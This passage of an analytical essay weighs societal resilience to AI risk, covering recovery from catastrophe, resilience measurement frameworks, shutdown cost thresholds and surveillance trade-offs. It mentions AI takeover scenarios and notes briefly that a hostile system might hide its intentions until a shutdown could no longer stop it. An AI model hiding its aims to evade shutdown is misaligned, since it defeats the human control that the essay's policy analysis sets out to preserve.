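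One could also add resilience as a fifth layer. If it had a 20 per cent chance of working when the other four had failed, it would reduce a 6.25 per cent chance of doom to 5 per cent, and a 66 per cent chance to 52 per cent. But Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have an argument against oversight that also applies to resilience. They want humanity to survive for thousands of years, and even a risk of 0.01 per cent a year adds up to a 26 per cent chance of disaster within 3,000 years.

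This is a good argument against relying on resilience forever, but a weaker one against using it to get through the next few decades. In that time people might learn to align AI or agree on a ban, and either could greatly lower the yearly risk.

The philosophers think an accident might lead to a ban, so they share the worry about preventing accidents in Cappelen's argument about the climb to Armageddon. An accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if nobody can blame an easily fixed defect. Resilience therefore has an advantage over measures that stop accidents altogether. In a city with good emergency services, the accident would still happen and investigators could still publish its cause, but fewer people would die. The smaller death toll might also make a ban less likely. Even a large toll does not guarantee a ban, since cars kill over a million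 people a year and governments have not banned them.

### Catastrophe and the failure to recover

Most of the dangers that resilience reduces would leave survivors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) separates catastrophe from three permanent outcomes: human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and the permanent disempowerment of humanity. A claim that an AI failure would lead to one of these outcomes through a catastrophe needs separate evidence that the failure would have serious effects, that it would spread widely, that it would defeat attempts to stop it, and that people would then fail to preserve or rebuild what they need.

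Adding recovery to the worked example changes the picture considerably. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people fail to recover in 5 per cent of cases after misuse or an accident but in 90 per cent of cases after a successful takeover:

| | Risk that society fails | Risk that it fails and never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Robust society | 5.5% | 3.7% |
| Fragile society | 15.6% | 4.6% |

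Fragility nearly triples the risk of catastrophe but raises the risk of a permanent one by only about a quarter. Someone mainly concerned with extinction could therefore accept the whole fragility argument and still give AI takeover higher priority. Fragility should be a much greater worry for anyone who cares about the hundreds of millions of people who might die in a recoverable disaster.

But fragility may make recovery harder too. If the fragile society failed to recover from misuse or an accident in 25 per cent of cases, its permanent risk would rise from 4.6 to 6.9 per cent. The things that help people rebuild differ from those that prevent a collapse, so a country with excellent cybersecurity might still lack seeds, tools, printed manuals and communities that can feed themselves.

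*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats the ability to prevent a catastrophe separately from the ability to recover from one, and notes that both may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure. Where they do, one failure can remove both. For example, a seed bank is little use if the disaster destroyed the servers that held its only catalogue. But recovery does not require restoring the world as it was, because a different civilisation could still offer humanity a good future.

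If people gradually lose power without any disaster, then to recover it they need the right to make important decisions, alternatives to the AI systems they use, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Governments would have to protect these in good times, because people might lose them without any emergency that made the loss obvious.

### Measuring and building resilience

Bernardi and colleagues think society should adapt to AI as well as restrict it. People can intervene in the chain of events that leads to harm by avoiding a harmful use of AI, defending against it, or remedying its effects. For a cyberattack on a hospital, police could arrest the criminals before they strike, technicians could update the hospital's software, and staff could practise working on paper. These measures complement one another because each deals with cases that the others miss. Bernardi and colleagues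 expect restrictions on AI models to become less effective as training costs fall and more developers release powerful systems without safeguards.

Governments need to know where they are weak to decide which measures to pay for. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework of Gandhi and colleagues suggests signs such as reliance on digital services (for vulnerability), how quickly organisations install security updates (for coping capacity), and checks on synthetic DNA orders (for adaptive capacity).

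Gandhi and colleagues suggest that AI companies, as well as governments, could use the results. A company might set stricter limits on dangerous requests from users in countries with weak defences. These limits would be difficult to enforce because users can disguise their location, and they would not stop an attacker in a well-defended country from striking a poorly defended one.

Their trial on Australia found gaps in the cybersecurity workforce and in the screening of chemical and biological purchases. The data were also thin. They found a useful index of health security with detailed scores, but nothing comparable for cybersecurity. They considered including loss of control over AI but left it out because researchers had not yet defined it well enough to measure a society's readiness for it. In the worked example, resilience does little against takeover, so that omission matters less.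 The trial also leaves out cascading accidents, such as AI failures in financial markets, which is more serious because resilience could help a great deal there.

In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted the framework to companies that supply AI agents, AI systems that plan and use tools to complete tasks. Such a company can make society more vulnerable by spreading its agents through critical services, and more resilient by giving customers ways to monitor, stop and correct them. Simons and colleagues chose 16 indicators and looked for evidence of each in 21 of Microsoft's public documents.

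Microsoft's documents best covered measures the company had reason to take anyway, such as verifying the identity of agents, testing their abilities and selling security products. They were weaker on measures that could conflict with its commercial interests, including firm limits agreed in advance, obligations to shut agents down in an emergency, public reporting of incidents and compensation for people whom agents harm. One would expect this pattern if resilience is a public good. But the study examined only one company, and documents can't show what its engineers do. Nobody has yet checked whether other researchers would classify the same passages the same way.

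The second *International AI Safety Report* found that efforts to build resilience were uneven and largely untested. According to Simons and colleagues, the report gives much the same reason as Manheim for organisations investing too little in resilience. Some tests would be fairly cheap. A hospital could turn off its AI systems for a day and count the delayed treatments, and a bank could ask specialists to attack its systems. Simons and colleagues propose testing their indicators by checking whether companies that score well have fewer or less severe incidents. Without such tests, a government can count its stockpiles and plans but can't tell how much they would reduce harm.

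### Why being able to bear a shutdown makes it easier to order one

A government that can shut AI systems down safely is more likely to do it in time. Suppose officials receive a warning that a widely used AI system is about to cause a catastrophe costing 10 trillion dollars, which a shutdown would prevent. If hospitals, banks and food suppliers depend on the system so heavily that a shutdown would cost 3 trillion dollars, shutting it down is worthwhile on average only if the warning has more than a 30 per cent chance of being right. If backups reduce the cost of a shutdown to 200 billion dollars, that threshold falls to 2 per cent. Officials can then act on early, uncertain evidence, while there may still be time.

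Nielsen considers it unrealistic to think that people could simply turn off superintelligent AI. We could hardly turn off Facebook or X if we decided that they did more harm than good, because they are part of daily life and powerful interests defend them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne warn of points of no return, after which AI is so deeply built into the economy that further development becomes harder and harder to resist. Resilience would not remove AI companies' political influence, but it would weaken their best argument, that society can't function without them. Governments faced the same difficulty in 2008 with banks that were too important to the economy to let fail.

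A shutdown order reaches only the systems whose operators obey it, so it would not stop a criminal who runs an open model at home. A sufficiently capable hostile system might hide its intentions until a shutdown could no longer stop it. If officials ordered a shutdown whenever the chance of catastrophe was 2 per cent, about 49 of every 50 shutdowns would prove unnecessary, and people might stop supporting them even if the policy was sensible on average. Stopping one system or one dangerous function would be less disruptive than stopping all of them, but companies would have to design their services so that one part can stop without the others.

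Planned shutdowns would help show whether the backups work. They would also keep staff in practice, making the next shutdown easier. Microsoft's weak coverage of shutdown obligations suggests that companies won't volunteer for this, so regulators may have to require it, as they do fire drills.

### Cost, false reassurance and surveillance

Ivan Vendrov, who reviewed Nintil's essay, objected that it takes far fewer resources to make a dangerous technology safe than to make the world safe from it. He compared relying on resilience to dealing with self-driving cars by building taller barriers beside every road, or with nuclear war by building bunkers. Nintil conceded that this is usually true, but replied that there may be little choice, because even if one developer makes its AI safe, someone else with worse intentions may build or modify a system.

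Fire protection shows how expensive this can be. Nielsen cites an estimate that the United States spent 273 billion dollars on it in 2014, while fires caused 55 billion in losses. Together these came to about 1.9 per cent of GDP. Losses would be much higher without the spending, so spending five dollars for every dollar of loss isn't necessarily wasteful. The society in the example would also benefit from spending heavily. If failure would cost it a full year's GDP, reducing the risk by ten percentage points would be worth about a tenth of a year's GDP, or 1 per cent of GDP each year for ten years.

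Vendrov's comparison is most convincing for measures that are useful only against AI. It is less convincing for better ventilation, which also reduces ordinary infections, or updated software, which also stops ordinary criminals. These measures can recover some or all of their cost even if advanced AI proves harmless. Bunkers are harder to justify, and a country that spent its whole budget on them would have chosen badly even if the danger was real.

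Resilience can also encourage people to take more risks, as levees encourage them to build on flood plains. In the worked example, making society robust reduces total risk from 15.6 to 5.5 per cent. If people then felt safe enough to build more dangerous AI, and the chance of an attempted takeover rose from 5 to about 18 per cent, the whole reduction would be lost. Resilience scores could make this worse, because a country could rank first for resilience to AI and still be far from safe. The ranking compares it only with other countries and covers only the dangers that researchers know how to measure.

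Simons and colleagues warn that technology companies have used the word "resilience" in promotional material and in arguments against regulation. The word can misleadingly suggest that the technology is inevitable and that everyone else has a duty to adjust. If a company's product creates a risk, the company could pay for some of the defences, for example through a tax or liability for damage.

Defences vary widely in how much surveillance they require. Stockpiles, backup power and paper records require none. Other measures monitor materials or equipment, such as synthetic DNA or the specialised chips for training large models. These affect relatively few people, but they can miss things. A company that checks DNA orders against a list of known viruses may not recognise a new one, and limits on chips do little about models that people have already downloaded. Bostrom's system of watching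 everyone could in principle catch more, but it would threaten liberty much more.

People can sometimes reduce a danger without surveillance. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the natural ones, and some scientists fear that immune systems would not recognise them. Nielsen describes how, in 2024, many of the scientists working towards mirror life publicly abandoned the work and explained why. This kind of restraint is most effective when only a few specialists can do the work, and AI might greatly increase the number of people who can.

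Nielsen has also explored provably beneficial surveillance, which he now thinks can work only if it spreads power more widely. The fragility argument also supports this view, because a single agency with live access to everyone's homes and messages would be the most valuable target for the organisers of a coup or a hostile AI system. Separate bodies that each watch one kind of material would be less efficient, but an intruder who captured one of them would gain much less.
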